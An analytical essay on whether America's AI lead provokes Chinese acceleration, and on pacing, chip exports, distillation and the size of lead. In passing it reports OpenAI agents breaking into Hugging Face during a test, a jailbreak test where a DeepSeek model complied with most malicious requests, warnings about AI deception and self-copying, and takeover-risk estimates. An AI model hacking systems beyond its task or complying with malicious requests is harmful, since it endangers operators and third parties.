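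But the planning began earlier. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a New York Times investigation, traces it to June 2014, when Xi Jinping spoke to China's leading scientists. Xi had read a forecast that China would be the biggest market for AI-driven robots, and asked whether Chinese industry was good enough to make them. Right after the speech, Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering formed a group to develop a long-term strategy. Parts of the 2017 plan use almost the same wording as a paper Pan later wrote.

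AlphaGo can't have started the planning, which was already under way 21 months before it beat Lee Sedol. Its win may have raised AI's priority. Several ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, two months after the match. But the cabinet had already named AI as a priority in July 2015.

Investors also shifted towards Chinese AI companies, which received 48 percent of the world's AI start-up funding in 2017, up from about 11 percent the year before, according to the research firm CB Insights. Some of the largest sums went to face recognition companies such as SenseTime, which had helped the authorities to monitor the Uyghur minority. AlphaGo may have made investors keener on AI in general, but the Chinese state already wanted to buy what these companies were selling.

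### ChatGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, was a bigger surprise. Chinese researchers had focused less than Americans on large language models, the technology behind it. According to Enikos, some commentators who had been talking about Chinese superiority in AI now asked why the breakthrough had happened elsewhere.

Chinese companies responded to ChatGPT within months. Baidu launched its own chatbot in March 2023. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* quotes a source saying that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek might not have built language models at all and would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had been considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design until ChatGPT convinced him that language models were a good bet. Gwern expects governments to react the same way to proof that a technology works. The companies' reaction didn't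 depend on how far ahead OpenAI was, since ChatGPT would have been just as convincing if Baidu had been three months behind.

The Chinese government's most visible response slowed the country's AI companies down. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking on ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for chatbots and worked through the first approvals. The regulators mostly wanted to control what chatbots would say about politics and society. The government probably wouldn't have accepted that delay if it had seen the gap with American AI as an emergency.

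Later Chinese spending on computing is also hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because the United States had imposed its chip controls less than eight weeks before ChatGPT was released.

### DeepSeek and the alarm in America

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched the one OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. This made the American lead look small. If fear of falling behind drives Chinese effort, that effort should then have eased a little.

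Instead, official interest grew. Within weeks, Xi met Liang and other technology executives and told them it was time for private companies to show what they could do. In April, he called for self-reliance in AI hardware and software at a Politburo meeting, according to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025). Over the year, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more for AI, according to Folha de S.Paulo's *Xi Jinping coloca IA no centro da estratégia econômica da China* (2026). Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years. DeepSeek's success was also "a shot in the arm" for other Chinese labs that were short of chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025).

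This seems to fit the contest models, in which a follower tries harder once it has a real chance, better than the provocation argument. But DeepSeek's R1 can't be the only cause. China set up an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups in January 2025, so officials must have been planning it before R1 came out. In April, the United States also raised tariffs sharply and blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which gave Xi a separate reason to talk about self-reliance.

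DeepSeek's R1 alarmed the leading country, the United States, as well. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in one day, mainly because investors worried that companies would buy fewer chips if they could train good models so cheaply, so the fall isn't good evidence of fear of China.

People in Washington drew the opposite lesson. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes fresh calls for deregulation after DeepSeek's R1. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page newspaper advertisement that week telling President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War", though he had been making that case for years. R1's effect on American spending is less clear than its effect on the debate. Private investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, but Microsoft had announced its plan to spend about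 $80 billion on data centres before R1 appeared.

The alarm has also outlasted the evidence for it. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans are still shocked by DeepSeek, although tests have consistently put Chinese models behind. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off a smaller shock in July 2026. David Sacks argued that it showed the United States shouldn't slow AI with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in one global ranking, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, as newer American models overtook it.

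Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China had done little more than publish a goal. One good model from a rival, or even just the rival's ambition, can evidently alarm a country that is still ahead. Such alarms would probably be more common if its lead were smaller.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, mostly large American companies, to help them fix their systems. In June, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep its two most advanced models from all foreign nationals, though it later lifted the restrictions on the less powerful one.

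Early Chinese commentary was fairly respectful, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* found few observers who doubted Anthropic's claims. A publication for Chinese start-up founders worried that if companies stopped selling their best models, labs that were behind could no longer train on the outputs or even find out how the models worked. This fear of no longer being able to learn from the leader's models would apply to a short lead as much as a long one.

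Officials were more anxious. Mint (2026), carrying a Wall Street Journal report, says Beijing "responded with alarm" and pushed Chinese companies to match the technology. The main events of the next few months were:

- **June.** The cybersecurity company 360 unveiled what it called "China's version of Mythos". Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, said such a weapon "cannot be held only by others" and warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could scan China's systems for flaws but not the reverse.
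- **July.** Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had been discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) whether to restrict foreign access to China's best models.
- **August.** Bloomberg reported that officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic was denying it to China. They weren't preparing any immediate action against American AI companies. The same month, Z.ai said it had matched Mythos.

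The pressure on companies comes closest in this history to the response that the provocation argument predicts, but it is less clear how much extra effort it produced.

Z.ai's announcement came about four months after Mythos, which is within the usual delay of four to six months that AI Under Heaven gives between an American release and its Chinese equivalent. Chinese progress partly follows the American pace because Chinese developers copy American AI, as Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports. Chinese models can therefore improve quickly after an American advance even if nobody in China works any harder.

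It also isn't certain that anyone in China has matched Mythos. In December, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese equivalent to be months away. According to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability, but said 360 had made up for this by combining them with security databases and automated tools. Zhou sells security software, so he has a commercial reason to stress the threat.

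The proposed restrictions on Chinese models, described in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, would protect China's existing models without speeding up its research. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Chinese lab leaders told the Asia Society that the government wasn't pressing them to stop publishing their models.

#### The data-centre plan

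In June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported a draft Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres over five years. This was the largest sum to emerge after Mythos, and the article called the plan Beijing's most aggressive effort yet to lay the foundations for AI.

The timing is misleading, because the five-year plan that China's legislature approved in March already included the idea of a national computing network. The data centres also belong to a wider infrastructure programme that includes water and electricity. An analyst quoted in Semafor's *China’s $300 billion plan to build more data centers* (2026) expected the economy as a whole to benefit most. Mythos might have made the data centre plan larger, but nobody has published an earlier draft to compare it with.

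Spread evenly, the plan comes to $59 billion a year. That is about 8 percent of the $725 billion that American technology companies were setting aside for AI in 2026, and about 0.3 percent of China's economy. NASA's budget in 1965, near the peak of the race to the Moon, was about 0.7 percent of America's economy. So the plan would be a serious commitment, but not on the scale of the Moon race, and Beijing hasn't officially confirmed it. *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the total could reach $738 billion if it included the power grid.

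Beijing's treatment of American chips is better evidence of its priorities. At the end of April, three weeks after Mythos, it still wasn't letting companies import Nvidia's H200. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, called this "a huge mistake" that protected chipmakers while directly harming AI companies. From August, Beijing let some H200s in, but only a few. If its most urgent goal had been to match Mythos, admitting the chips would have been the quickest way to help AI companies do that.

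The effect of the lead can't be isolated in the case of Mythos, because the jump in capability came with a new threat to Chinese computer systems and a refusal to let China use the model. The complaints from officials and Zhou were about the threat and the refusal. It is also too early to see the full response. China sets its budget each March, so the first one drawn up after Mythos will appear in 2027.

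### Did spending follow the gap?

Stanford's AI Index gives private investment by country and year, though later editions sometimes revise the figures. State spending is much harder to date, so the table lists only large announcements. Economists cited by Folha de S.Paulo estimate that state-led funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, or under $8 billion a year on average. The estimates of the gap for 2025 and 2026 come from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, and the earlier ones are rough comparisons of release dates.

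| Year | How far behind China was | Private investment in China | New state commitments in China | Private investment in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | No comparable estimate | $17 billion | – | $53 billion |
| 2022 | No comparable estimate | $13 billion | – | $47 billion |
| 2023 | About a year or more (time to match GPT-4) | $8 billion | – | $67 billion |
| 2024 | Shrinking to about 4 months by January 2025 | $9 billion | $47 billion chip fund | $109 billion |
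| 2025 | 6–10 months | $12 billion | $8 billion AI fund, $138 billion venture fund for several technologies | $285 billion |
| 2026 | 4–7 months by mid-year, perhaps 9 by November | $16 billion for start-ups in the first quarter | Draft $295 billion data-centre plan | Full-year figure not yet available |

(The American figure for 2025 is higher than the $258.9 billion that Wilkins reports, which looks like the same Stanford number with two digits swapped.)

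Chinese private investment was lowest in 2023, when America's lead was probably widest, and recovered as the lead shrank. If the provocation argument were right, investment should have done the opposite, but this is weak evidence against it. Private investors want profits and don't have to worry about national security. Chinese venture capital was also in a general slump in 2023, after a government crackdown on technology companies and a property crisis. And the figures leave out what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. Sentinel DKG's *AI Chip Investment Surge Amid Geopolitical Competition* reports that start-up funding tripled in the first quarter of 2026, but that was before Mythos.

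Growing evidence that AI is useful fits the private investment figures better than a Chinese reaction to America's lead does. Private investment has risen in both countries since 2023, which makes sense if both were responding to the same evidence. It has risen much faster in America.

Chip supply probably explains part of that difference. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Chinese lab leaders at a Beijing summit in January 2026 named computing power and export controls as their main obstacles. Tang Jie of Zhipu warned that the gap might be widening. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 percent. These lab leaders knew they were behind and wanted to catch up, but they couldn't get the chips. In November, Zhipu reportedly postponed new models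 because it had lost access to some of the computing power it rented abroad.

The same shortage limits the state. The data-centre plan would use Chinese suppliers for at least 80 percent of its technology, so it can't move faster than Huawei and its competitors can make chips. A frightened government might therefore spend more on chip factories and show little immediate change in AI.

The record is too short to separate these explanations, because there are only three shocks to study and the trend was already upwards. If Chinese spending would have risen in four years out of five without any shock, there is about a 50 percent chance that it would have risen after all three even if they had no effect. The science and technology budget, one of the few steady official series, shows no jump. *China doesn’t want to catch up with the US in tech* (Liu, 2026) reports that the budget for 2026 grew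 by 10 percent, the same pace as in the previous two years.

### What Chinese officials say about being behind

Xi has talked about AI as a competition that China must win since well before ChatGPT, and his remarks in 2026 do not suggest a sudden emergency. In February, on a visit to a technology park near Beijing, he said that China should use its ability to concentrate resources on major tasks. In March, he told local officials to seize "the strategic high ground in science and technology". Both remarks came before Mythos. Later in the year, he urged the financial system to invest more in advanced technology, and to do so early and for the long term, as Hindustan Times' *Xi-Trump meeting* reports.

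Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sounded more worried in September. Writing for the journal of China's internet regulator, he called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with America. The first of the six risks he listed was that hostile forces would use AI to spread political rumours. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, though he didn't accuse anyone of using them against China. This fear of what particular American models could do to China is closer to the vulnerability that drove earlier arms races than to worry about being some number of months behind.

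Anxious statements from Beijing don't always signal that China is about to accelerate, because Chinese officials also fear AI itself. In 2025, the internet regulator warned that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Its 2026 update added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. Xi said in July that AI must always remain under human control. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, and the state planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The legislation and standards will probably slow Chinese AI, if they affect its pace at all.

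For now, Chinese labs seem to be putting catching up first. Engineers at these labs told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed remote while they were still months behind. Qian, interviewed for the same report, suggested that researchers at American labs may see more dangerous things because their AI is more advanced. If so, being behind makes Chinese researchers less afraid of AI itself, and a smaller gap might make them more cautious.

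### Does Beijing accept being behind?

Many China specialists think Beijing isn't trying to win the race that Americans have in mind. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and aren't aiming for AGI. They put more weight on making models cheap and efficient, getting AI widely used, and building it into robots and other physical products. RAND describes the official targets for 2030 in similar terms. The government wants AI to become a $100 billion industry and add more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. It also wants AI tools to reach 90 percent of Chinese society, though it hasn't explained how it will measure this.

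Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow" in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. China would take about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it would accept models one or two years behind America's, and smuggle chips and steal ideas to keep the gap from growing. It would try to win by using its weaker AI in factories, robots and weapons while America's better AI was used to answer questions from data centres.

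If Beijing is content to follow closely, it doesn't need an emergency programme whenever the US moves ahead. That would explain why the science budget didn't jump, and why Beijing was willing to make its AI labs wait for Chinese chips.

Some Chinese companies do want AGI, though. Tang told Z.ai's employees in July that the company would spend two years on AI that can improve itself. The official preference for practical uses may also be partly forced on China, since Chan lists the shortage of chips and money among its causes. If chips became plentiful, Beijing might decide that the frontier mattered. It is also unclear whether the strategy is working. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* points out that surveys disagree about which country uses AI more. And Beijing didn't seem content to be behind in hacking once it had seen Mythos.

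Still, the specialists' view fits the government's spending better than the provocation argument does. An American lead of several months, which Chinese lab leaders acknowledge, has not produced anything like Stalin's decree after Hiroshima. The EUV project is the nearest equivalent, but it is a response to China losing access to chipmaking machines.

Alexander thinks Chinese leaders tolerate the gap because they don't believe in superintelligence, and that they would be far less relaxed if they did. He also mentions, but doesn't accept, the argument for a modest lead, which is that independence in chips is currently something like China's fifth national priority and an overwhelming American lead might make it the first. Nothing since 2023 has tested this argument, because the gap has stayed well short of the two years or more that IFP hopes for.

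## Could the United States keep its lead modest, and at what cost?

The United States could shrink its lead, but it would struggle to hold the lead at a chosen size or to convince China that it would keep it there. The main drawback of a smaller lead is that it would leave less time for safety work. Leaders of several American AI companies want to slow down while that work catches up, and a country that is only just ahead can't slow down for long without falling behind.

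*Pacing* means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. It became a serious proposal in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support the tools needed for it. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) listed ways to do it in *How to pace the US frontier*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk did the same that weekend. President Trump refused, and after meeting Xi Jinping later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

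None of these people wants a smaller lead for its own sake. But pacing is one of the few ways to shrink the lead, along with selling China more chips and letting it learn more from American research.

### Ways to narrow the gap

#### Selling chips

Changing the gap by much takes a lot of chips. By IFP's figures, Chinese labs would need four times their current compute to narrow the gap by six and a half months, not counting any gains from copying.

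China could use those chips for much more than training models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute, so it can run roughly nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China's compute quadrupled, that advantage would fall to little more than two to one. That is a lot to give up for a few months' change in the gap between the best models.

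China also has to want the chips, and Beijing kept most of Nvidia's H200s out after Washington approved them. Washington can't easily widen the gap again, partly because it can't take back chips it has already sold. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes Chinese companies renting American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is harder to stop than direct sales. A harsher crackdown could lead Beijing to restrict the rare earths used in American missiles and drones.

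#### Letting China learn from American research

American companies already share a great deal with Chinese ones, mostly without meaning to. Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models and adopt efficiency improvements that American labs have shown to work. They read researchers' blog posts, hear about ideas through social contacts, and may benefit from stolen secrets. They can also save money by waiting. If a lab buys the same specialised training data as an otherwise identical rival, but a few months later and for a tenth of the price, it gets the same result and can spend the savings on something else.

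Without this copying, China would be 13 to 14 months behind by ChinaTalk's estimate, about twice the present gap. The United States has a fairly modest lead today partly because it hasn't stopped the copying, and the simplest way to keep the lead modest would be to keep letting it happen.

American companies are trying hard to stop this copying, though. They now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic has early evidence that these measures cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI found that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

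It is unclear how long this will last. Resellers in China offer access to American models through foreign servers, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the models' answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning is least useful for programming, where the user can still see the code and the steps the model took, and can run tests to check the code. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs have copied most in programming and come closest to the American frontier there. The size of the lead therefore depends partly on how well companies can prevent copying, which the American government doesn't control.

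#### Pacing

Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a temporary pause on improving the best models, including models that companies use only internally. After that, the government could require each company to spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable in private. Alternatively, the government could let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Eventually, independent assessors might enforce a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

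Leicht and Singer (2026) explain in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that companies must first agree on what to limit and on who checks that they comply. The government must then remove legal obstacles to their cooperation, such as antitrust law, and bind companies that refuse to join. Trump has shown no interest, and Leicht doubts that Congress will act in time.

All these rules control only how fast American AI advances, so their effect on its lead over China depends on how China responds.

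### Would China slow down too?

ChinaTalk argues that if the United States slowed down, China probably would too, because its labs would have less to copy. The usual fear is that China would keep its current pace and overtake the United States.

Suppose American companies work at half speed for a year and make only six months' worth of progress. If China keeps its full speed, an American lead of seven months falls to one. But if half of China's progress normally comes from drafting, China makes six months' progress from its own work and only three from following the slower American frontier, so the lead falls to four months. The one-half is made up for this example, because ChinaTalk estimates how far drafting has advanced China, not what share of each year's progress it supplies.

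Copying the leader also helps less as the gap closes. A lab that has caught up has nobody left to copy, so it would need to make its own discoveries to take the lead, and Chinese labs are short of the compute for that. But if Chinese companies could copy less, they would have more reason to invest in their own research.

Parrack is optimistic for a different reason. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. Pacing might not even slow the lab much. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks.

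American companies could come closest to setting the size of their lead by slowing down until they were, say, six months ahead, then matching China's pace. But they would need to know how fast Chinese labs were moving, and public estimates of the gap have errors of several months. If they slowed too much, they might not realize it until they had lost the lead.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that if AI is doing most AI research by the time slowing down matters most, progress may be so fast that even cutting compute by a factor of five or ten would gain little time. He still expects a compute advantage to allow a moderate slowdown.

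#### Holding back releases

Labs could also keep building at full speed but test new models for longer before releasing them. Capabilities would grow as fast as before, so this isn't pacing. It can still slow China, because Chinese labs can't train on a model's outputs until they can use the model.

Release delays also make the public gap (between released models) differ from the true gap (between the best models each side has built). By ChinaTalk's figures, the public gap is about seven months and the true gap about nine. The table shows what might happen if American labs waited another six months before releasing each model.

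| | Public gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 7 months | 9 months |
| Six months' extra delay, Chinese progress unaffected | 1 month | 9 months |
| Six months' extra delay, which costs China six months of progress | 7 months | 15 months |

ChinaTalk expects an outcome between the last two rows, with the true gap holding steady or growing. Delaying releases is therefore a poor way to narrow the lead, though it might make the lead look narrower.

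### Would Beijing notice a modest lead?

American restraint can calm China only if China can see it. In the last row of the table, the public gap is the same as today, although the true lead has grown by two-thirds. Beijing can't tell from public releases whether an American company has slowed down or is withholding its best model.

Compute is easier to see, because about 99 percent of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. But compute is also where America's advantage is greatest. Holding American models to a six-month lead would leave the country's chips in place, so Chinese officials would still see a rival with nine times their computing power and would have to ask how quickly it could pull away if it dropped that limit.

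American officials describe a bigger lead than tests show. At the September summit, Trump put it at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two. He also said he didn't want to share the technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays a clip of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing China as "trailing substantially" and promising to keep the lead. In another clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warns that America can't lose the "AI arms race". Beijing presumably discounts some of this as boasting, but the United States would find it difficult to present its lead as modest while the president was telling reporters it was large.

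### Why a promise to stay slightly ahead is hard to believe

If the United States announced that it would stay about six months ahead of China and no more, it would be promising to slow down whenever its lead grew and to speed up whenever its lead shrank. Churchill's promise to keep the British navy 60 percent stronger than Germany's was similar, and he meant it to convince Germany that competing was pointless. The Chinese government might see the American promise as a plan to keep China in second place permanently.

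China would also have good reason to doubt an American promise to slow down if the lead grew. The United States would be most tempted to break the promise after a breakthrough that offered a decisive advantage, which is also when China would most need it to hold. The promise would also depend on the private companies that build the models and on the next president, who might take a different view.

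Parrack's case for pacing shows why keeping the lead modest is difficult. It appeals to Americans partly because the United States could slow down without giving up its advantage. It could spend twice as much on AI research as China does, extend its lead, and still have plenty of compute left for safety. That is a sensible argument to make to American policymakers, but it would do little to reassure their Chinese counterparts.

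Commentators in Chinese state media already doubt that American companies mean what they say. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted by Global Times, predicted that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

### The case for a large lead

In May 2026, Anthropic called on the United States and its allies to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips abroad, and prevent distillation. It wanted these measures to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, so that China would not match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030.

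Part of the argument is that a rival could get to use a dangerous ability first. If a Chinese lab had built a model like Claude Mythos before an American one did, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Anthropic also worries that China would use advanced AI for surveillance and repression, and thinks an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression.

#### Safety under pressure

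Anthropic also expects near parity to make AI less safe, because companies in both countries would feel pressure to release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them for fear of falling behind. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* had similarly argued that every month of lead matters for safety and that a tight race is the most dangerous kind. In most formal models of AI races, near parity also reduces safety.

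The evidence Anthropic cites is less convincing. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any results from safety tests as of last year. In an American government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for American models. This shows that Chinese labs have been less careful than American ones, but they were behind at the time, so it doesn't show that a larger American lead would make them safer.

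It also isn't clear that a lead over China takes much pressure off American companies, because they compete with each other. In July 2026, when the United States was months ahead, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry. A national lead makes it safer for all American companies to slow down together, but does much less for a single company that slows down alone.

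#### How much time a lead buys

Amodei gives the most direct reason for wanting a large lead. In his essay, he argues that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer because AI now helps build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack shows what badly behaved agents might do once they are more capable. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies spent the time making AI reliably do what people intend.

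His plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic has committed to doing this regardless of what other companies decide. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Until that last step succeeds, the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. In passages quoted by Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Amodei warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow by more than their lead. He wants that lead to be "as large as possible" to give democracies breathing room.

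If American companies halve their speed until China draws level, while China keeps its full speed, a lead of L months lasts 2L months and American companies put off L months' worth of progress. If China instead slows to three-quarters of its old speed, as in the drafting example, the lead lasts 4L months and American companies put off 2L months' worth.

| American lead | Delay gained if China keeps its full speed | Delay gained if China slows to three-quarters speed |
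|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Today's lead of about seven months would therefore allow the year of delay that Amodei wants only if China slowed down too. The one-to-two-year lead that Anthropic called for in May would be enough whether or not China slowed down. Cutting today's lead to three months would remove more than half of the available delay in both cases.

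But the table also shows that slowing China to three-quarters speed gains as much time as doubling the lead. If China fully matched the American slowdown, the lead would never run out, however small it was.

#### How much safer would a longer lead be?

In a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Greenblatt estimates that the chance of an AI takeover would be around 20 percent if Anthropic were the leading AI company with a three-month lead. Greenblatt thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years, if that time were used well for safety work, but doesn't expect anyone to have a lead that long. Greenblatt puts the overall chance of takeover at about 40 percent.

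These are one researcher's guesses, and they concern a company's lead over all its rivals rather than a country's lead. A company three months ahead of China might be only weeks ahead of an American competitor. Still, the guesses suggest that neither a modest lead nor Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would make AI safe by itself, and that how the leader uses the time matters a great deal.

Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the models or the methods behind them, and leading labs aren't on track to protect themselves against a determined government. A company worried about suddenly losing its lead to theft might gain more from a few months spent on security than from a few months of extra progress.

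### How large a lead would be enough?

If the purpose of a lead is to give time for safety work, someone has to decide when it is large enough to start using that time. Qian doubts that anyone will. People in Washington told Qian that America should first tighten export controls and stop distillation, so that it would feel more comfortable pacing AI development later. Judging by the policies they favoured, their implicit answer to how large the lead should be was "the larger, the better".

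Qian attributes this to anxiety about China as much as to measurements of the gap, because people also count China's engineers, electricity and data as signs that it will soon catch up. Qian thinks these matter little during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin working on AI at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips.

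A larger lead in models would do little to reassure someone who worries about power stations, so "get ahead first" could remain an argument against slowing down however far ahead America got. Trying to get ahead first could also defeat its own purpose, because one way to extend the lead is to let AI improve itself faster, which is what pacing is supposed to restrain.

This is a serious problem for Amodei's argument, but it adds little to the case for a modest lead. If Americans feel insecure with a lead of seven months, they will probably feel more insecure with three and be less willing to slow down. A government that wanted to pace AI development might do better to choose the size of the lead in advance, such as 12 months, and commit to slowing down once independent tests showed the United States had reached it.

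#### How Beijing reads a call to slow down

China's government took Amodei's essay as an attack. Asked about the calls for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

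The essay recommends that American companies slow down, which on its own would help China catch up. But it also recommends keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models. The charge of containment fits these restrictions much better than the slowdown, so this reaction is mostly evidence about the effects of denying China technology.

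Global Times also quoted experts who saw no real difference between the companies that wanted to slow down and the American officials who refused to, because both wanted to preserve American dominance. The same article repeated Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent for the gap, so state media complain of containment while telling readers that the American lead is tiny. Both messages may be propaganda, but they give little reason to think that a smaller lead would end the complaint.

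Leicht and Singer don't expect Beijing's refusal to be permanent. Singer thinks that it reflects the current rivalry and that Beijing may change its position when Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their models.

#### How would China react to an overwhelming lead?

Bauschard fears that an overwhelming lead could provoke an attack or sabotage, and complains that supporters of such a lead don't say what China would do about it. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay, where Amodei fears that AI will escape human control but assumes that it will obey whichever government is ahead. If the winner can't control its AI, a large lead is worth much less.

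Another critic, in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, thinks Amodei overlooks the *security dilemma*, in which one country takes steps to defend itself, a rival sees them as aggression and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. *Please don't win the AI race* illustrates this by asking Americans to imagine that China is ahead. If they would find a promise of benign Chinese dominance hard to trust, they can see why Beijing might not trust the same promise from the United States.

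Amodei's earlier essays seem to imply that democracies should use overwhelming power to undermine authoritarian governments rather than make deals with them. Greenblatt, who shares Amodei's concern about AI risk, thinks this message encourages those governments to race harder and makes a deal that benefits both sides less likely. The United States could drop the message without giving up any of its lead.

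These critics offer arguments about how Beijing might think but little direct evidence from Beijing. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is within the range that Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thinks China can tolerate. He thinks only a gap of four or five years would be disastrous for China.

But Anthropic describes that lead as still growing in 2028. A government may accept a steady two-year gap but not a growing one, for the same reason that declining powers are more likely to start preventive wars. Chinese leaders might also find a much smaller gap intolerable if they came to share Amodei's expectations of AI.

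### Reassuring China without shrinking the lead

The United States might make a large lead less alarming by changing how China expects it to use that lead. It could give assurances, share safety information, or accept limits that both sides can check.

Assurances require little sacrifice from the United States. Mazarr's proposal for a mutual promise not to attack AI programmes, for example, would not reduce America's lead at all. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI, with a separate dialogue on AI planned for November. Such a channel could stop an escaped AI agent from being mistaken for a government attack, but Beijing would still not know what America will do with a much more powerful model.

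The summit is also a small test of Anthropic's claim that talks with China go best when America has a large advantage. Trump thought the advantage was large and took it as a reason not to share. In Stafford and Trager's bargaining model, a leader also loses interest in a deal once the laggard is no longer much of a threat. A larger lead may therefore make America less willing to bargain, even if it gives America more to bargain with.

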